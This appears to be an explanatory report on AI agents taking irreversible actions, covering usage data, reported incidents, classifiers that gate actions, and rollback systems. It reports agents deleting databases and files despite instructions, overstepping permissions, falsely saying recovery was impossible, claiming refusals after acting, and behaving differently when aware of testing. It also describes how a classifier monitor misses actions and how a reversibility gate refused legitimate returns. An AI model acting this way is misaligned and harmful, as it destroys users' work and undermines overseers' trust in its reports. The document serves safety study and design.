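The study is also limited to Anthropic's models. Some calls came from tests, and Anthropic couldn't tell whether the financial trades in the sample were real. For privacy reasons, its staff couldn't inspect the underlying data, although they checked Claude's classifications against internal data where they could.

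### How closely people watch

The 73% figure for human involvement is an upper bound. When Anthropic checked the classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it classified a call as having no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. At least 27% of the calls therefore seem to have had no human involvement, though a person may have reviewed the work later without the data showing it.

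If irreversible calls were as likely as others to have a human involved, about 2,200 of the roughly 8,000 in the sample would have run without one. The true number could be lower, because companies may require approval for these actions, or higher, because some agents are built to take them. One group of calls with high autonomy scores sent meeting reminders automatically, and another traded cryptocurrency.

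Human involvement was also less common in harder work. Claude identified human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% of calls on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Long runs are more likely to resemble the complex tasks.

Anthropic used Claude Code sessions to study how supervision changes with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic attributes both changes to experienced users watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong, instead of approving each step.

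That is plausible, but Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The most experienced users are also unusual. The data covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five a day.

People can interrupt an agent only while they are watching it, and many interruptions have nothing to do with mistakes. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32%, and stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. If the same proportions hold for experienced users, they supply context or a correction in about 3% of turns.

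Newer figures suggest that people approve fewer actions. Anthropic reported in August that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks switched off. As of June, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without approval, and that share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. In October the company announced that automated checks, the default in Claude Code since August, would also become the default in most of its other apps, which people use for office work as well as programming.

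Claude Code goes back to asking a person for approval after its automated checks block three actions in a row, or twenty in a session. At Gusto, which makes payroll software, about 10% of sessions since mid-May had included at least one blocked action. Some of those blocks may have been false alarms, so the figure doesn't measure how often Gusto's agents were about to do damage.

### Harm in flagged sessions

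Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions comes closest to measuring actual harm. It found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated checks. The sessions came from accounts that allow such use of their data, and the grading model scored each on two scales from 0 to 10. One scale measured the severity of any harm, with overwriting a temporary file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database 7, and leaking a company's entire source code 10. The other scale measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The two percentages count harm scored 7 or higher, but the gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested.

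Because the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, they don't show how common serious harm is overall or which setting is safer per session. If each setting had 100,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 of the manual ones and 3,000 of the automated ones, the same percentages would mean 63 harmful sessions under manual approval and 72 under automated checks. The real numbers may well favour the automated checks, as the experiment with paid testers did, but Anthropic's post gives only the percentages.

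The grading also depends on what the session record contains. A deleted table is easy to see there, but a wrong figure that a customer relies on a month later may not be.

Anthropic also describes three actions by Claude that its automated checks blocked during internal use. In the first, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In the second, it tried to shut down programs across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of processors. In the third, someone asked it to set up read-only access to billing, and it chose a role with full administrative control. None of these actions did any damage, and they became public only because Anthropic was promoting the feature that blocked them.

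### Databases that came back

One of the first widely reported deletions by an agent happened in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with an agent from the coding platform Replit. He posted on X that the agent had deleted his live database during a code freeze, after he had told it to change nothing. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it worked.

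The backup helped only because Lemkin ignored the agent's account of the damage. If he had believed it, he might have started rebuilding the database by hand, and the error would have been permanent even though it was technically recoverable.

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, came closer to a lasting loss in April 2026. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that a Cursor coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's database in nine seconds. According to *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026), the agent had been troubleshooting a test environment when it found an access token for the company's infrastructure, and it reportedly deleted the backups too. Those backups, like GitLab's second server, were not protected from the mistake.

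The founder, Jer Crane, asked the agent to explain itself. It wrote that deleting a database volume was "the most destructive, irreversible action possible" and that nobody had asked for it. The agent had deleted the volume to fix a problem with login credentials, despite a rule against destructive or irreversible actions without explicit permission. The model wrote this explanation afterwards, so it isn't reliable evidence of why the agent acted, but it does show that the model could classify the action correctly when asked.

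Crane initially said that reservations from the last three months were gone, which suggests that the newest copy he could find at the time was about three months old. PocketOS recovered its data two days later, after a 30-hour outage. But rental firms had lost access to bookings and customer records over a weekend, and the recovery would not have helped any customer they had already turned away.

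### Files on personal computers

On 4 November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber the pages in an old set of lecture notes. According to Cross, he came back from lunch to find that Claude had deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes on constitutional law. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* reports that the agent apologised for its "carelessness". Baude recovered the files through Dropbox, which had kept earlier versions where Claude couldn't reach them.

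Baude noticed the deletion quickly, probably because he was using the syllabus that term. If Claude had deleted only notes for a course he teaches every other year, he might not have looked for them until Dropbox had discarded the old versions.

In August, a programmer posted on Reddit that Claude Opus 5 had deleted his whole user folder while making a backup. After the deletion, the agent wrote, "Sorry, typo." Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* explains that the agent was trying to remove a backup it thought it had put in the wrong place. It was using Unix-style commands on a Windows computer, where the same folder can have two different paths, and it mistook the user's real folder for the misplaced copy.

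The deletion was an attempted repair. Until then, the worst the agent could have done was leave an unwanted copy taking up disk space. In the repair model, a repair either works or leaves things as they were. But here, as when Knight Capital rolled back its working servers, the repair did far more damage than the error it was meant to fix.

Cross also mentions an account from September that nobody has independently verified. A developer told Claude Code to change only a test copy of a project. The agent reportedly deleted about 48,000 of the original files in 103 seconds, along with the local history that would have let the developer restore them. The cause was a directory junction, a Windows feature that makes one folder lead to another, so part of the "copy" may have been the original.

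If the account is accurate, the agent deleted about 470 files a second, roughly twice the average rate of the faulty script at Kyoto University. Nobody can notice a mistake and interrupt it at that speed, or in the nine seconds the PocketOS deletion took. Interrupting an agent helps when it spends an hour on the wrong approach, but the only defences against sudden deletions are a check before the command runs and a backup the agent can't access.

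In the Replit, PocketOS and September cases, the user had reportedly given the agent an instruction that should have prevented the deletion. Unlike an instruction such as "don't touch the original", withholding write access protects the original even if the agent mistakes it for a copy.

### The television series

On 14 October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had erased the finished edit of a whole season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show due to start on 22 November. The production company, Mastiff, had supposedly given the agent access to its server. The loss amounted to many hundreds of days of work, according to *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026). The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a technical breakdown that day but said it knew nothing about an AI agent.

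Gil (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*, pointed out that Aftonbladet's sources were anonymous. Other outlets were less careful. Prada (2026), in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season*, compared the case to PocketOS and wrote that "it happened again", under a subheading that gave TV4's explanation, which was human error and a failed backup.

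TV4 then investigated and found that a person had deleted the series and no AI was involved, according to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026). The finding is TV4's own, but it is attributed to a named official, programme director Mia Lindqvist, while the rival account has only unnamed sources. The case therefore doesn't belong on a list of agent failures.

The TV4 incident is still a useful example of partial recovery. The backup failed, so nobody could restore the finished episodes, but the raw footage survived and editors can make the season again. They will have to repeat much of the original editing work, and the new edit won't be identical to the lost one. TV4 has moved the premiere to 2027, a delay of at least several weeks. Whether such a loss counts as recoverable depends on how much repair work is considered acceptable.

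### Mistakes that stayed quiet

The deletions above were obvious to the owners as soon as they looked, but a false tip to the Philadelphia police was not. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a police site about unsolved murders, where the model submitted a form indicating that it might have information about a killing, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

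The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the site's records. The site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists sensitive forms among several kinds of unintended action, and describes the real-world impact of the cases found so far as minimal. That seems fair for this case, but the impact was minimal because a spam filter happened to stop the tip, not because anyone noticed the mistake. If the tip had reached a detective in July, a correction in October could not have recovered the time spent on it or undone a call to the victim's family. The police also had no practical way to find the error, since a false tip from an AI model can look the same as one from a person.

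Another case took even longer to surface. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's system during a cybersecurity test. Claude had been told it was in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of such tests for similar cases and published three in July. The search had missed a set of records, and Anthropic found the January case only in August, while preparing material for METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the case.

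The company then widened its search to about 481 million records. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four cases, but no others that were as serious. This is fairly good evidence that such break-ins were rare in Anthropic's testing, though the scans could have missed some.

Few employers could search their agents' work on this scale. Internet connections leave recognisable traces, such as web addresses, but an ordinary office error like a wrong exchange rate would be harder to search for because it looks like any other number.

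### Which mistakes make the news

Slow corruption has none of the features that make sudden deletions easy to report. After a sudden deletion, the owner can see that the files are gone, the agent's last command is often still on the screen, and the agent may write an apology that makes a good headline.

Suppose an agent tidying a list of suppliers in March changes one digit in a bank account number. In June the bank rejects a payment, and a clerk looks up the right number and retypes it. The agent's error took three months to detect, but the clerk will probably assume that a colleague made a typing mistake. If the agent had changed the amount of a recurring payment instead, the payment might have gone through without prompting anyone to look.

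Public records could be heavily skewed toward sudden deletions. In an invented example, agents cause 10 sudden deletions and 1,000 silent errors, and the public hears about half of the deletions but only one in a thousand of the silent errors. There would then be five reports of deletions and one of a silent error, and readers would conclude that deletions were the main problem. The experiments with long chains of edits, where the better models corrupted more than they deleted, give some reason to expect real reports to be biased in the same direction.

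Like the postmortems, these reports can't show how often people recover. Lemkin, Crane and Baude all got their data back, but that is only three cases, and people may be more willing to report an incident that ended well.

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells software for protecting data from such accidents, so it benefits from a high number, and the count isn't a failure rate without the total number of agent runs. A case can also enter such a list within a day and need removing by the end of the week, as the television story shows.

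The true number is still probably much higher than 188. In the benchmark runs that Rahman and colleagues audited, agents took roughly one unsafe and irreversible action in every 1,500 steps. At that rate, Anthropic's sample of tool calls would contain about 670 such actions. Deployed agents get closer supervision than agents in benchmarks, and they may run on better models. But even at a tenth of the benchmark rate, the sample would contain about 67, and it covers only a small part of one company's traffic.

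Better usage data would track mistakes over time. Anthropic says it can't reliably link separate requests from its customers' software into whole runs, so it can count the emails agents send but can't trace a wrong figure in one of them back to a bad look-up two days earlier. Its customers could trace such errors themselves. A firm that recorded which agent last changed each entry in its accounts, then audited a random sample of those entries three months later, would learn how many errors had survived and how many someone had already acted on.

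## Tests of whether agents can recognise irreversible actions

An audit three months later finds errors after people have acted on them. An agent that recognised an action as irreversible before taking it could check its work while any mistake was still easy to fix.

Irreversible actions are hard to recognise because the same command can be harmless in one situation and destructive in another. For example, programmers use Git to save versions of a project, called commits. The command `git reset --hard` makes the project's files match the latest commit and discards any later changes. It does nothing if the programmer has committed everything, but it destroys a morning's work if they spent the morning editing without committing.

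To tell these cases apart, an agent needs to know:

1. What the action will do. This command discards edits to files that Git tracks, but generally leaves alone new files that nobody has added to Git.
2. Whether a usable copy of the earlier state exists. Git can list uncommitted changes, and a text editor or a nightly backup may hold a copy that Git doesn't.
3. Whether the agent has the authority to restore that copy. If it sits in a company backup, recovery may depend on an administrator.
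4. Whether anything has left the system. Discarding a commit on one computer doesn't remove it from the computers of colleagues who have downloaded it.
5. How long recovery stays possible. If the command also moves the project back past some commits, Git normally keeps the abandoned ones for about 30 days.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: the earlier state was recorded in full, the agent can write it back without help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. An audit log, for example, may record the earlier state without giving the agent a way to restore it.

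### Learning what can't be undone

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards by trial and error, studied how to recognise irreversible actions before office agents existed. In 2017 Eysenbach and colleagues trained programs to return to their starting state and to stop before actions that made a return unlikely. In 2021 Grinsztajn and colleagues trained a network to guess which of two observations came first. If a whole vase always appears before a broken one, the program treats breaking it as irreversible.

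Krakovna and colleagues penalised an agent for losing options, comparing the states it could still reach with those it could have reached had it done nothing. If doing nothing would leave ten states within reach, and pushing a box into a corner leaves only six of them, the agent is penalised for the four it lost. Turner and colleagues instead penalised changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals.

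These methods are hard to carry over to office work. A program can learn by breaking a thousand simulated vases, but no firm will let it learn by deleting real ledgers. Nobody can list all the possible states of an office. A program that learned only from the order of events might conclude that adding a ledger entry is irreversible, because ledgers nearly always gain entries over time. Useful work also often closes off options on purpose, as when a firm sends a customer an invoice, so a penalty for every lost option would discourage the agent from doing its job.

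### Classifying actions in advance

Alternatively, people can write down what each tool does. Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five classes and suggest how much freedom an agent should have in each.

| Class | Meaning | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | The action changes nothing outside the agent | Act freely |
| R1 | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then tell the user |
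| R2 | A known further action makes good the effect at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3 | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4 | Nobody can undo the effect or make it good | Never act without approval |

Their classifier decides by fixed rules, without using an AI model. It starts from the class of the tool's broadest effect, then checks whether the details of the call match a narrower, safer form. Any tool it doesn't recognise gets R4. A database query doesn't qualify as safe just because it begins with SELECT, the command for reading data, since it can still call a function that changes something.

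These rules classify an action by the tool and the details of the call, so on their own they would put `git reset --hard` in the same class whether or not there was uncommitted work. A firm can work around this for private files by having the harness save a copy before the action, which lowers the class to R1. If the save fails, the original class applies.

With help from AI, Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. They put 62.1% of the tools in R0 and 21.5% in R4. The R4 share is compatible with Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible, because agents read far more often than they send or delete, and the labels are deliberately cautious.

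The labels are only drafts. Sufi, one of the scheme's inventors, reviewed 150 of them, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, and reached a rating for 148. Half of these ratings matched the draft, and nearly all the others were higher. Sufi often disagreed with the draft about whether an exact undo existed, and only one of the 31 tools in R1 kept its class. Much of the disagreement was about who might have seen a change and who could reverse it.

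POLAR, the system that Kang and colleagues built, gives each action a score between 0 and 1 instead of a class. Before a call that changes something, it searches a handwritten list for actions that would reverse the change, and checks their conditions against the current database. An exact inverse can score 1. A compensating action scores less, depending on what the user would lose, such as a cancellation fee. An irreversible step scores 0, as does any effect outside the system. If the reversal takes several steps, the weakest one sets the score:

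φ = min(φ₁, φ₂, …, φₙ)

POLAR blocks the call if φ is below 0.80. A reversal with steps scoring 0.99 and 0.81 would therefore pass with a φ of 0.81, but a single step scoring 0 would cause POLAR to block the call.

The scores are less precise than their decimals suggest. The people who wrote the list chose the weights behind them, and nobody measured how often the reversals work. The threshold also matters a lot. About a third of the 979 plans that POLAR approved scored 0.81 or 0.855, so a threshold of 0.90 would have blocked that third.

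### When the undo does damage

Waghmare and Sufi also carried out some of the reversals their labels assume. In one experiment, an agent edited a file, someone else edited a different paragraph, and the harness then restored the copy saved before either edit. This erased both edits in all four versions of the test. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy with both later versions, removed only the agent's edit. When both edits were on the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to sort out.

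Undoing a commit went wrong in a similar way. The usual method moves the project back by one commit, so if a colleague had committed after the agent, it removed the colleague's commit from the project's history and left the agent's in place. The colleague's file stayed on disk.

In a database test, the loss was less visible. The agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and deleting the table destroyed the row. The database then looked the same as before the agent started, so a check that compared the two states would have reported a perfect recovery. Restoring the old booking count in Garcia-Molina and Salem's flight example would also erase changes others had made in the meantime.

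One result contradicted the draft's classification of Git commits as R1. When the agent committed in the middle of an unfinished merge, undoing the commit restored the files but lost Git's record that a merge was in progress. Reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and none of the three restored it in a rich-text editor. An agent would need to know both the browser and the kind of editor to tell whether unsaved text could be recovered after closing a tab.

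These experiments show how an undo can fail but don't measure how often it does. Waghmare and Sufi chose cases to test particular claims and used small artificial files. They didn't test people writing at the same time or expired backups. Their classifier passed all 738 checks, but the expected answers came from the classifier's own rules, so the result shows only that the software follows those rules.

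### What happens when labels control an agent

A gate is a check that can stop an action before it runs. Waghmare and Sufi estimated the effect of their gate by replaying 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Some runs contained instructions planted by an attacker. In 29 of these, the researchers could link a successful attack to a particular action, and the gate would have required approval before that action every time. A simple rule requiring approval before every change would have caught 18 of the 29. The gate would have caught the other 11 only because it treated web retrieval as a way for data to leave the system.

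In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the gate would have paused for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for the simple rule, so judging reversibility didn't reduce interruptions. The gate would have paused roughly one call in five, and only 119 of the 770 successful harmless runs would have finished without a pause. Most of these runs were simulated customer service, where changing orders and bookings is much of the job, so pauses would probably be less frequent in work that is mostly reading.

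Kang and colleagues tested POLAR in new runs in which six small and medium-sized models served simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. POLAR raised the average score in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. The gains were largest for weaker models at the airline, where Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.29 to 0.47. Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the six models at the airline, fell from 0.66 to 0.54.

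In the shop tests, the score of the larger model, gpt-oss-120B, fell from 0.46 to 0.21. POLAR most often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods. A return may well be hard to reverse, but that isn't a good reason to refuse it, because customers have a right to ask for returns and exchanges.

Even the airline gains may have little to do with recognising reversibility. Kang and colleagues also tested a version of POLAR that accepted only exact inverses. The airline list contained none, so this version came close to banning all changes. The restricted version raised Qwen3-8B's score by 0.087, while the full system raised it by 0.080 in a comparable test. Some airline requests break the company's rules and should lead to no changes, so a weak agent can probably improve its score just by making fewer changes.

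### An AI model as the gate

In auto mode, Anthropic's Claude Code uses an AI classifier to judge actions. The classifier does not check file reads, or edits to files inside the project, because programmers can review the edits and reverse them with version control. It checks most other actions, including shell commands and changes outside the project folder.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations so the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also leaves out the results of tool calls, which might contain an attacker's instructions. A fast first stage answers only yes or no and errs towards blocking. If the first stage flags an action, a second stage reasons about the same information before deciding.

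Anthropic's figures from March 2026 show what the second stage gains and loses.

| | False alarms, in 10,000 ordinary tool calls | Misses, in 52 real actions that went too far |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

In 1,000 ordinary calls, the second stage reduces false alarms from 85 to 4, but it more than doubles the share of dangerous actions that get through. The miss rates are rough because they are based on only 52 dangerous actions.

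In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed set of changes, and the classifier would treat this as permission to overwrite the shared history.

In the original design, the classifier also couldn't tell whether `git reset --hard` would discard uncommitted work, because it didn't receive the list of uncommitted changes even if the agent had just produced one. By August, Anthropic had changed the design, and the classifier now gets the project's current Git status before any command that could discard uncommitted work.

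This was one of several improvements around that time. Apollo Research, an AI safety testing company, had inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, and its miss rate on the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. We can't tell how much the Git status contributed, and deliberate attacks may not resemble accidents. Auto mode, which blocked far more dangerous commands than the paid testers did, also stopped the mass deletion on Anthropic's computing cluster. That case was probably easier, because the commands looked destructive whatever the state of the cluster.

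### Tests of the agents themselves

A gate matters less if the agent rarely attempts anything destructive. OpenAI began testing for destructive actions after noticing that its coding agents were more likely to destroy data when they encountered edits the user had made during a run. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) lists `git reset --hard` among the dangerous commands that a simple request such as "clean the folder" can lead to. In training, a simulated user kept making conflicting edits, and the model earned a reward for leaving them alone.

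On the resulting test, where 1 is a perfect score, GPT-5-Codex, released in 2025, scored 0.66 and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88, according to the copy of OpenAI's results on OwnYourAI. In March, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) added a harder test, in which an agent must undo its own changes after a long run while keeping the user's. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports four models' scores on both tests.

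| Model | Avoided destructive actions | Undid its own changes perfectly | Preserved the user's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

GPT-5.3-Codex was much better than its predecessor at avoiding destructive actions but worse at undoing its own work. An agent can learn to leave other people's changes alone and still lose track of its own changes, which it needs to identify before it can repair a mistake.

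Progress then stalled briefly with GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored slightly below GPT-5.5 on avoidance, though OpenAI had removed the extra instructions to be cautious that earlier models received. The *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) also describes a case from OpenAI's own use. A user authorised the agent to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers). The agent couldn't find them, so it chose three others, stopped the programs running on them and deleted working files. It later acknowledged that this might have destroyed uncommitted work. The agent failed to recognise that its permission covered only the machines the user had named.

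By September the results were much better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in simulated workplace software. The tasks had ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar files, but each had a safe solution. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a written policy on when the agent must ask the user.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra with policy |
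|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

Destructive actions were much rarer than unauthorised transactions, even for the older model. Tests that cover only deletion would therefore miss the more common problem in office work, and a payment can be just as hard to reverse as a deletion. The written policy more than halved the older model's overall rate but made little difference to GPT-6 Astra.

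OpenAI warns that a rate of zero in such tests doesn't prove an agent is reliable elsewhere. In a separate simulation based on 54,218 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. This category includes deleting cloud data without approval. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being in a test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so some of its caution may not carry over to real work.

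An agent can recognise that an action is harmful and still take it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that analysis of its internal workings suggested it represented them as transgressive at the time. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents know when not to act, found that some agents took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database described the action correctly, but only afterwards.

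Whether agents recognise an irreversible action may depend partly on when they are reminded of the consequences. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) tested agents in an artificial world where they could read records and then travel back in time once to change something. Anything they had read became fixed, so reading the wrong record could rule out the change they needed to make. Four of the five models made this mistake in a quarter to three quarters of attempts. A one-sentence reminder in the rules prevented a third to a half of these mistakes for three of the models, and putting the same reminder on every record prevented most of them. The models could work out the consequences, but did so reliably only when prompted at the moment of decision.

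### Errors that pass every check

Nearly all of these methods judge one action at a time, so they are poorly suited to catching the wrong exchange rate, which can become permanent even if every action is labelled correctly. On Monday the agent types 1.08 into the ledger. If the ledger is in the agent's project folder, auto mode doesn't send the edit to its classifier, and if there is a saved copy, Waghmare and Sufi's scheme would classify the edit as restorable. On Wednesday the agent emails the profit figure to the owner, who isn't an outsider. The first action that clearly requires approval is Thursday's payment, which looks routine, and the mistake becomes permanent when the owner approves it.

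Gates also run only when an agent proposes an action, so they can't catch a backup expiring or a filing deadline passing while the agent waits for a reply. Waghmare and Sufi's records can include the length of an undo window, but none of their experiments depended on one running out.

To catch this kind of error, an agent would have to track how much work depends on figures nobody has checked. An unchecked exchange rate that affects one entry on Monday might affect 40 invoices, a profit figure and a batch of payments by Thursday. Before any irreversible step, the agent could list its unchecked figures and look up the ones that the most work depends on.

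None of the tests above measures this ability. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, finds a related gap in several common benchmarks, which count a payment or message as correct if it completes the task, even if the information behind it later turns out to be out of date. The survey describes one benchmark, Momento, that comes closer because agents have to treat what they learned in earlier sessions as information they may need to confirm before acting. That tests whether an agent rechecks old information, but not whether it notices that more and more work depends on that information. Waghmare and Sufi's gate keeps some history, because once an agent has read data, it treats sending anything to an unapproved destination as irreversible. But the gate only tracks where information might go, not whether it is true.

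More checking also has a cost. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends closer monitoring when the stakes are high, the actions are hard to reverse and the agent has a lot of freedom, but warns that badly calibrated monitoring can overwhelm the people who receive the alerts. A check is worth making if

p · d · L > C

where p is the chance of a mistake, d the chance that the check finds it, L the loss this would prevent, and C the cost of the check, including any delay.

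Suppose there is a 1% chance that the exchange rate is wrong, and that correcting the payments afterwards would cost $50 for each of 40 invoices. Looking the rate up again would almost certainly reveal the mistake, so the check is worth about $20 and takes a minute. Asking the owner to approve each payment is worth far less. If the owner has a 5% chance of noticing that an amount is wrong, each request is worth 2.5 cents, or $1 for all 40 interruptions. (The figures are invented, and the second calculation assumes that spotting one wrong payment wouldn't lead the owner to the others.)

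Frequent requests can also lower d if people stop paying attention, as Anthropic's paid testers seemed to in longer sessions. Auto mode avoids some of this by sending a refusal back to the agent, which usually finds another way, so most false alarms lead to one extra attempt and need no human attention. OpenAI has started to test whether agents ask for unnecessary confirmation to avoid doing the task.

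Waiting for an answer can also make a mistake permanent. If an agent books the wrong hotel with free cancellation until Friday and asks on Friday afternoon whether to cancel, an answer on Monday comes too late.

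## Tests of undo and rollback systems for agents

An agent wouldn't need to recognise every irreversible action in advance if its harness could undo the action afterwards. This is the best argument that engineering can keep mistakes easy to fix. If the harness saves the state after every step, someone who finds a mistake a thousand steps later can send the agent back to just before it. Redoing the work then takes little more than computing time.

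In the repair model, a long run with slow repair left about 4.4 permanent errors. If rewinding cut the chance of an open mistake becoming permanent from 0.008 to 0.0001 per step, the same run would leave about 0.1.

### Rewinding files and context together

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, describe software that sits between an agent and its working folder. It works like this:

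1. The software records every call to the model and every tool call, along with the results.
2. After each call, it saves the folder in a hidden Git repository. A checkpoint pairs the model's context before a decision with the files as they were at that moment.
3. An agent that thinks it is stuck can ask for a list of up to 80 checkpoints, with a summary of what happened after each.
4. The agent picks one and writes a note to its earlier self about what went wrong and what to try instead.
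5. The software stops the run, restores the files and rebuilds the context from its records. It adds the notes from all rewinds so far, and the agent continues from there.

Rebuilding the context doesn't rerun any tools, so an email the agent sent before the checkpoint won't go out twice. But an email it sent after the checkpoint will be missing from the restored agent's context unless the note includes it.

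Zhuang and colleagues tested the system on MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering tasks they adapted from five benchmarks. Each task has 5 to 12 hidden requirements, which a program checks in order. After each submission, the agent learns the first requirement it failed. The run ends when the agent meets every requirement or fails the same one five times in a row. The table shows the share of tasks solved, averaged over three runs.

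| Strategy | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Carry on, with a safety model reviewing each action | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| Start again with notes on earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

Starting again is the most informative comparison, because it also clears away any damage. AgentRewind beat starting again by about 10 points with the larger model and 8 with the smaller one, though the second difference could be chance.

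In one task, GPT-5.4 mini had to repair an astronomy library and catalogue some image files, six of which were deliberately broken and had to stay broken. The catalogue program was run with the wrong setting and overwrote the six files with valid images. The agent that continued from there couldn't recreate the originals exactly. The agent that started over got the files back but lost its finished library repairs each time, and it failed after 26 restarts. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the point before cataloguing, kept its repairs and completed the task.

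MettleBench probably favours rewinding. Many of its tasks involve operations that ordinary tools can't reverse, and Zhuang and colleagues kept a task only if doing its steps in the wrong order led to failure. On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which other researchers designed, AgentRewind solved only about four more than continuing without rewinding.

Zhuang and colleagues also took 50 failed runs and let the agent resume from where each had stopped. The agent solved 8% of them by carrying on and 30% by rewinding. With rewinding, 35 runs still failed, even though the agent could return to any earlier point and knew which requirement it wasn't meeting.

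Partial rewinds did badly. When the software restored the context but not the files, the success rate fell from 87.8% to 43.9%, below the 62.2% for not rewinding at all. In that state, the files include later work that the agent's context doesn't record. Restoring the files but not the context gave 65.9%.

The benchmark also alerts the agent that something is wrong, which doesn't happen with a silent error. The bookkeeping agent would have had no reason to rewind on Tuesday, because nothing had rejected its ledger. AgentRewind restores only files in the working folder, so it can't reverse network requests or changes in other services.

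### Undoing repairs that make matters worse

A system can also look for damage itself. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a team of agents that repair faults in cloud systems and score the severity of a fault as

μ = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L

where A is the number of active alerts, V the number of broken service commitments, L the number of unhealthy machines, and the w's are weights.

Before a repair, the repair agent records the score and the state of the system. It then carries out a plan of up to 20 commands, while the software saves each change on a stack, along with whatever is needed to reverse it. If the score is higher at the end, or the system has crashed, an undo agent reverses the changes, starting with the latest. The repair agent can then try another plan, up to nine times. In one example, installing a faulty version of a program raises the score from 15 to 30, and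 the undo brings it back to 15.

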